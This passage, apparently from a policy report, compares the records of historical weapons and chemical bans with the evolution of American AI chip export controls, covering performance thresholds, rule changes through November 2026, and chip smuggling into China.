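Eight states declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The rest belonged to Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a country that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely reported to be South Korea. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. Members also destroyed 74 of the 97 weapons factories they had declared and converted the other 23 to legal uses. The work took 26 years, although the treaty had set a deadline of ten, extendable to fifteen.

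That achievement covers only declared weapons, and Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its air force then attacked rebel areas with chlorine, which it could obtain from industry, and in 2017 with sarin, which it should no longer have had. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. OPCW investigators later attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. Their most recent finding, published in January 2026, concerns a helicopter attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016 that injured 35 people.

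OPCW experts also identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government at war. Inspectors gained broad access only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. More than 100 sites may have been part of the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026.

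Even with a friendlier government, the work has gone badly at times. In January 2026 inspectors reached a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then that someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. They promised an investigation.

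Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, but several governments accuse it of chemical attacks since then. Dutch military intelligence concluded in July 2025 that Russian troops were using chloropicrin, a choking agent, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches, according to a Kyiv Independent article in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025). The OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from the battlefield on three visits to Ukraine, but did not establish who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks.

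The OPCW may name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria because members gave it that power in 2018, but it has no standing mandate to do so elsewhere. Its staff also cannot open an investigation unless a member state asks, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its Executive Council. Members can refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In November 2023 they did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, which reduced its influence but did not end the allegations.

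On this evidence, the convention has been good at eliminating large arsenals that governments were willing to declare, but much weaker against governments that use small amounts and accept being accused of it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it failed far worse as a result. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Much like the general purpose criterion, it bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can do little more than consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the treaty, could veto any action by the Council.

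The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It built a supposedly civilian network called Biopreparat, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them.

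The secret came out mainly through people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts spent a few days visiting four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. Earlier inspections might not have found it, since a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax.

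Diplomats spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans products rather than weapons. It phases out the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund to help them switch.

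Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members. Without this rule, a company could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipped the product back. Staying outside also meant losing access to most of the world's supply, and every UN member state eventually joined. Industry also had alternatives, which helped. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and was already developing replacements.

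Air samples from stations around the world showed that someone had broken the ban on CFC-11, a chemical once common in foam. Reported production was close to zero after 2010, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had instead risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

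The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. China's government denied that the problem was so large, but it inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level. The violation had lasted about six years before anyone published evidence of it, and ended soon afterwards. Unusually, nobody had to enter a factory to prove that someone was cheating. It also helped that China's government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers.

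### Leaving the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. Its government argued that it needed mines to defend a border of more than 1,300 kilometres against a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

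Ukraine, also a member, announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends.

The five countries that withdrew did so legally, by giving the six months' notice the treaty requires, and most other members stayed. But they had accepted the ban when a land war with Russia seemed unlikely, and they dropped it when they thought they might need mines. A ban that members can leave in six months may offer little protection when the weapon matters most.

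### Measuring what a ban changes

Some of these bans may have succeeded because members did not want the weapon. Political scientists have examined this possibility most closely for the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and covers nearly every country. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea left the treaty in its first fifty years, and that no country had built the bomb while subject to its inspections. Those facts do not show how many countries would have tried to build one without the treaty.

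In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to estimate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on the spread of nuclear weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Simply comparing members with non-members is unreliable because countries choose whether to join, and those that want the bomb are more likely to stay out.

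CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the treaty's effect. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that membership made a country less likely to acquire a bomb.

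Matching works only as well as the measures it relies on. Ireland had no interest in a nuclear bomb and lost nothing by signing the treaty. South Korea had a secret weapons project in the early 1970s and ratified in 1975 under heavy American pressure. Both count as members, but the treaty could have changed only South Korea's behaviour, and even there the threat to the American alliance probably explains much of the change. Researchers cannot reliably separate the two kinds of country, because a government that wants the bomb has a strong reason to appear uninterested.

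Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to overturn their result. The CSIS analysis calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle with such data. The result is reasonable evidence that the NPT restrained some countries. The size of the gap between members and non-members is less trustworthy, because any hidden desire for the bomb that kept countries out of the treaty would exaggerate it.

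### When bans have held

A ban is easiest to keep if governments do not value the weapon much. Gas is unpredictable on a battlefield, and well-equipped soldiers have masks and suits, so a modern army can usually do more with explosives. In 1985, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stockpile, although the army planned at the time to replace part of it with newer chemical weapons. The convention committed the US to giving up chemical weapons entirely and permanently, and Russia made the same commitment. Gas is still effective against people without masks, and Syria used chlorine largely against them. Governments can also change their minds about a weapon's military value, as Finland did with mines.

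Substitutes also help bans hold. Chemical companies accepted the end of CFCs partly because they could sell something else, and armies that gave up gas still had artillery. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, seems to have believed that biological weapons could do something its other weapons could not. When a product has no good substitute, members of a ban give up more by complying and have more reason to cheat or leave.

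Detection depends heavily on the technology. CFC-11 escapes into air that scientists already sample, and a large stockpile of nerve agent needs guarded storage and special plants, but a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine institute. For this reason, drafts of an AI development ban rely on chips for detection. Detection also has to lead to consequences. China's government had the means and the motive to close illegal foam factories once scientists found the emissions, while investigators documented Syria's chemical attacks for years without stopping them. Chemical weapons inspections worked best when the country that owned the weapons wanted other governments to believe it was complying.

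A government gives up a weapon more readily if its rivals do too. Kaplow (2014) describes this reciprocity as the core of many agreements, and argues that members also consider a treaty's track record when deciding whether to keep complying. Under the CWC, the two largest owners of chemical weapons destroyed their stockpiles, and each could watch the other do it. Russia never joined the landmine ban, so Poland and the Baltic states were giving up a weapon that their neighbour kept. The NPT has lasted despite its unequal obligations, perhaps because many members worry more about a neighbour getting the bomb than about existing American or Russian ones, and some have an American promise of protection.

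Trade rules can push reluctant governments to accept the same commitments as a treaty's members, as they did for CFCs and probably for chemicals. This works only if outsiders need what members sell. Refusing to sell Russia landmines could not have brought it into the landmine ban, because it makes its own.

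## Writing and updating the list of restricted chips

Chip controls depend mainly on a performance limit set by officials, and exporters need a licence to sell chips above it to certain countries. Manufacturers make faster chips every year, so a limit that once covered only the world's best chips eventually covers ordinary ones unless officials raise it. Manufacturers can also design a chip that falls just below the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers even poisons that chemists have yet to invent, because it defines a weapon by what its holder intends to do with it.

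### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States faced a similar task with supercomputers, which scientists use to simulate nuclear explosions. American officials wanted to keep them from weapons programmes in Russia, China and elsewhere, so they rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers could calculate from a computer's design without running it.

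In the early 1990s exporters needed a licence for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, roughly a PC with an Intel 486 chip, according to Washington Monthly. By the summer of 1993 companies were preparing to mass-produce computers with chips that reached 200 MTOPS, 16 times the limit. These would have counted as high-performance computers under the Commerce Department's definition from a year earlier, which set the threshold at 195 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

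Officials then raised the limit again and again. For countries such as China and Russia, exporters needed a licence above these levels:

| Change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
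| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose more than 120-fold in eight years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an office PC was several times faster than the machines a Russian weapons laboratory had needed a licence to buy in 1996.

At least one Russian nuclear weapons laboratory wanted restricted computers enough to get them illegally. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached the laboratory without licences. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia moved the computers to a new commercial centre in the same town after two years of negotiations.

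### What officials could still control

The large increase of 1996 relied on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart asked which computers a government could still hope to track. They considered a machine's power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through resellers. A government can track a few dozen room-sized machines that the manufacturer installs itself, but not thousands of small ones that are resold. Goodman and colleagues thought that most models became too hard to track after about two years on open sale.

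They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Many American military programs ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 or more. A limit therefore made sense between the level officials could no longer control and the level the most demanding weapons work required.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They argued that a performance limit, at any level, is worth having only if some important military work needs high-performance computers, some hostile country could do that work, and the machines have features that make control possible.

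Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticized the original study in *Export Controls* (1998). It found that Goodman and colleagues offered no data to show that the machines were uncontrollable and did not estimate the cost of tracking them. They also did not assess what China or Russia could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. GAO's own enquiries suggested that neither country could easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 as the limit for military buyers.

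GAO's criticism of the evidence was fair, but Goodman and colleagues were right about the trend. By 2000 engineers were linking ordinary PCs into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) includes a photograph of a cluster in India, a country to which exports of fast American computers required a licence. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that people in many countries knew how to build clusters, though running one was harder. GAO now called the whole system ineffective because it restricted individual machines, and any buyer could combine several unrestricted ones.

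Officials also once raised the limit too early. The Bush administration justified raising it to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised that justification. According to IT World Canada, only one of the ten companies that GAO surveyed had a 32-processor Itanium system, and Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had no system with more than 16 processors.

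In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement for arms and civilian goods with military uses, replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that physical simulations need. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the new measure captured their performance poorly, and American officials later had to write another.

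### The mistake over intrusion software

Controls that rely on written descriptions are harder to correct than those that rely on numbers. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members tried to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They added controls on tools for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and on the know-how for developing it. Their definition covered software that gets past a computer's monitoring or defences and takes or alters data, or makes a program run outside instructions.

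Security researchers write such software all the time. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser will often write a short program that exploits it, to show that the flaw is dangerous, and send the program to the browser's maker. Under the new wording, sending it to another country could require an export licence. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft American version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk.

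The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted know-how exchanged to report flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The American version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. The 2013 text had been flawed from the start, because it described what spyware does, and defenders' tools do many of the same things. A test of intent, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would in principle separate spyware from defensive tools, but officials cannot tell from a piece of code what its owner plans to do with it.

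### Wassenaar since 2022

Every Wassenaar member, including Russia, had to agree to the 2017 correction. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, members have agreed on few substantial additions to the list. Their meetings are confidential, but Western officials say Russia has blocked proposals.

Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement now add goods to their national lists when the group cannot adopt them. By mid-2024 Spain, Britain, France and Canada had restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology. The United States followed in September 2024, and waived its licence requirement for countries with matching controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added such goods to the European Union's list for the same reason.

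National rules get round the Russian veto, but each government passes its own, so dates and wording differ. A company refused in one country may find a supplier in another that has not acted yet. Japan and the United States had the same trouble with supercomputers in 1993, when Washington raised the limit in their bilateral agreement to 2,000 MTOPS and Japan protested and went only to 1,500.

The United States wrote its AI chip controls alone, without relying on the Wassenaar Arrangement. It claims authority over chips from foreign factories that use American software or machinery, including the Taiwanese plants that make Nvidia's chips. Because it doesn't need other countries' consent, it can change its list faster than a group that works by consensus, but the list is also easier to use as a bargaining tool.

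### How American rules score a chip

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals. For the most important technologies, he said, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first AI chip rule followed on 7 October and set a fixed limit, with no plan to raise it as chips improved.

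The rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second threshold mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must constantly swap results. The bureau evidently set both thresholds so that Nvidia's A100 would just meet them. The A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

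Nvidia's newer H100 scored 989 × 16 = 15,824, with links of 900 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Its speed score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

The bureau closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test and defined the two measures the bureau still uses.

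Total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, times the bit length. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the number because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP usually equals the speed on the data sheet times the bit length.

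Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Under the October 2023 rule, the strictest controls apply to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second, milder category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

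The density limit is meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a fast chip into several slower ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into seven equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 2,260, which is below the main limit, but exporters would still need a licence because each piece's density would be 19.4. With ten pieces, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, too low for either test to apply. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large scale, probably because linking so many small chips reduces speed and uses more power.

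Nvidia found an easier way to avoid the restrictions with its next chip for China, the H20. It has the same area as the H100 but does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, just under 3.2. These figures put the H20 outside both categories, and such narrow margins must have been deliberate.

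| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Density | Links (GB a second) | Memory (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The last column shows why the H20 was better than its score suggested. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each word or piece of a word, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20 had faster memory than the H100 and could beat it at some of this work. The 2023 rule measured arithmetic speed, which limits training, but developers were starting to spend more of their computing on running models.

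In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The rule covered memory sold separately, mainly to keep it from Chinese chipmakers. Memory already built into Nvidia's H20 chips was still legal to sell.

In January 2025 the bureau also tried to deal with customers who misdescribe the chips they order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on a trusted list or evidence shows otherwise, such as a transistor count below 30 billion. The manufacturer must therefore classify the chip, which it knows much more about than any licensing officer does.

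### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, although the chip had not changed, so the April decision is hard to explain only as a late correction to a list that had overlooked memory. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the July decision to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

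President Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this into its January 2026 rule. It now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets the conditions on supply, testing and volume. The bureau named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau again seems to have chosen a threshold to fit an existing product, this time to allow its sale.

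The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP, and the same TPP as the H800, which the bureau restricted in 2023. Companies still need a licence, which officials may refuse. But the bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they might succeed.

Some of the conditions have odd effects. Shipments of a chip to China are capped at half of those to American customers. Taken literally, this rules out any chip that Nvidia sells only in China, since it has no American sales, and so encourages manufacturers to send China their American models instead of weaker ones. The easier review also covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, even though American officials could more easily inspect a data centre there.

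The chips must be exported from the United States, so those made in Taiwan have to be imported first. In *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) explain how this fits with a 25 percent tariff on imported chips that do not help build up American industry. Trump had announced the same share.

### Trading away the Affiliates Rule

The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and institutions that cannot receive American technology without a licence. It goes out of date even faster than the numerical limits on chips, because a listed company can register a new subsidiary in days.

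In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more by listed firms, so officials would no longer have to find and add each subsidiary. This was a sensible way to address a known weakness, but the rule was in force for about six weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.

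The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The bureau gave no reason, but the extension was probably part of the trade truce with China. The same day, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would hold off its own restrictions on 16 American organisations for another two months, to carry out what negotiators had agreed in the latest trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

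For more than a year, a Chinese company on the Entity List has been able to buy through a subsidiary that is not on it, unless another rule prevents the sale. This gap only partly affects chips, because buyers with a Chinese parent need a licence for the most advanced ones whether or not the buyers are on the list. It matters more for chipmaking parts, software and other goods that are less tightly controlled.

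### The rule of 16 November 2026

A week after extending that suspension, the government tightened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, deals with Chinese companies renting time on restricted chips in other countries. No performance limit could prevent this, because the companies don't import any chips. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same problem, the Remote Access Security Act, in mid-January (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

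Export law covers goods more clearly than rented services, so the bureau attached the new licensing requirement to the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data-centre owners also need a licence if they start renting to such customers after the chips arrive. Officials will judge applications case by case.

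According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this provision, but not 800. At full speed, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The new rule would therefore allow a single customer to do training that the treaty would forbid, though with far less computing power than a frontier developer uses.

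Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. Systems that recommend products or posts for online retailers and social media companies are exempt, which helps companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba keep their ordinary services running. The exemption also gives regulators another boundary to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

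The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies are exempt if exporters file reports, but they still need a licence if they rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers. Chip designers in some countries now find it harder to rebut the factory presumption of January 2025.

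Finally, the bureau repealed most of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion about which earlier requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to issue guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, a requirement dating from 2023, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that served Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

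### Technology or trade

Some of these revisions followed changes in the products that an engineer could measure. Officials raised the MTOPS limits because PCs had overtaken them, restricted the H800 because Nvidia had designed it around the 2022 rule, and added memory because it had become more important. After the October 2023 rule, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* cited press reports that the bureau would update its controls at least once a year, a reasonable pace for such corrections.

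The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was a trade policy decision. Chinese companies could set up subsidiaries as easily after November 2025 as before, and the dates in both countries' notices follow the diplomatic calendar. The decision to license the H20 three months after restricting it also looks like trade policy, especially given Lutnick's explanation.

The H200 decision is harder to classify. By January 2026 Nvidia was selling much faster chips in the United States, and the administration argued that Chinese developers who bought American chips would stay dependent on them. That is an argument about technology, which supporters of controls can dispute on the merits, but the 25 percent payment has nothing to do with how dangerous the chip is.

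The November 2026 rule also has more than one cause. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, so the technical case for the rule was old, but the politics had changed. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The government announced the rule as Trump left for a meeting with Xi, and Reuters noted that he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings.

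The administration was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department had not. The government skipped the usual notice-and-comment period before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This legal power lets officials respond quickly to new chips, but also to political events such as scandals and summits.

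Foreign governments and companies see only the changes to the rules. A Malaysian data-centre operator who planned a building in early 2025 has since faced a worldwide licensing system that nobody enforced, a promise to replace it, 18 months of silence and then a licence requirement with a 90-day deadline. Such an operator has less reason to turn away Chinese customers over a rule that may not last.

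### The case for a moving limit

A limit can be revised without having failed. Restrictions on computers that anyone can buy waste officials' time and hurt exporters for no gain. Goodman and colleagues warned in 1995 that trying to control machines below 7,000 MTOPS would damage the credibility of export controls in general. After the 1996 change, computer export licences fell from 395 a year to 42, which should have left officials more time for important cases. On this view, the aim is to keep a rival some years behind, so the limit should rise as everyone advances.

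John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a modern version in 2025. He wanted to let American companies sell China chips that were at most slightly better than those it could make in volume itself. Refusing to sell weaker chips achieves little because China can use its own, while selling much stronger ones gives away an advantage. The limit would depend on what China's industry could produce, not on Nvidia's latest product.

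That design is sound for protecting a lead, and better than the January 2026 rule, whose limit reflects what Nvidia and AMD had for sale. It needs reliable estimates of what Chinese factories can produce, and the current estimates are disputed. It also needs officials who will hold the limit down while American companies lobby to raise it.

Raising the limit as the market advances works less well if the aim is to prevent a particular danger, because the computing power needed to cause that danger does not rise with the market. The scientists who designed the first atomic bombs used slide rules. According to GAO, the Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May. The limit had risen with the computer industry,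 so civilian buyers in both countries could already import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, which was above the level that mattered for the two weapons programmes.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in October 2026 would need one chip for work that took more than twenty of the same chips three years earlier. The fixed limit of 4,800 TPP therefore became a weaker barrier to any particular dangerous ability each year, and a rising limit weakens faster.

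Clusters are a problem for either kind of limit. A TPP limit applies to each chip, and GAO found in 2000 that restricting individual machines does little if a buyer can link many weaker ones. Matching one H100's arithmetic takes nearly seven H20s, which is expensive and wasteful, but a large company can afford it. Some American rules also limit total computing power, which works only if officials know where the chips are. The October 2022 rule restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers above a set combined power. The worldwide framework of January 2025 would have capped most countries at about 790 million TPP each, but the government never enforced it. The shipment cap of January 2026 and the 12 million TPP threshold of November 2026 also apply to totals.

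## Leakage: smuggled chips and rented computing power

Officials often don't know where restricted chips end up. The best estimates suggest that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100 chips into China. Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of perhaps a million more in other countries. The smuggling broke American law, while most of the renting was legal until the November 2026 rule.

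### The route of a diverted chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Companies such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), Dell and Asus build them into servers, often eight chips to a machine, and sell these directly or through distributors. In a typical diversion, a front company outside China orders servers in its own name and gives a legal destination, such as Malaysia. Someone there repacks the servers and sends them to China, sometimes through Hong Kong, and a broker sells them to the final user.

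Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, predicted two smuggling methods. Smugglers could set up many shell companies that each bought a few chips from distributors, or a few real cloud companies that bought in bulk and sent most of the chips on to China. A cloud company arouses less suspicion because it has a data centre and paying customers. They thought the bulk method could move about 14,000 chips in 2025, against 1,500 for the shell companies. After allowing for what might go wrong, they forecast 5,500 chips for that year, with a range from 150 to 200,000, if smugglers aimed for large volumes and governments took no new countermeasures. They were right about the methods, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated 280,000 chips for 2025, far more than they had forecast.

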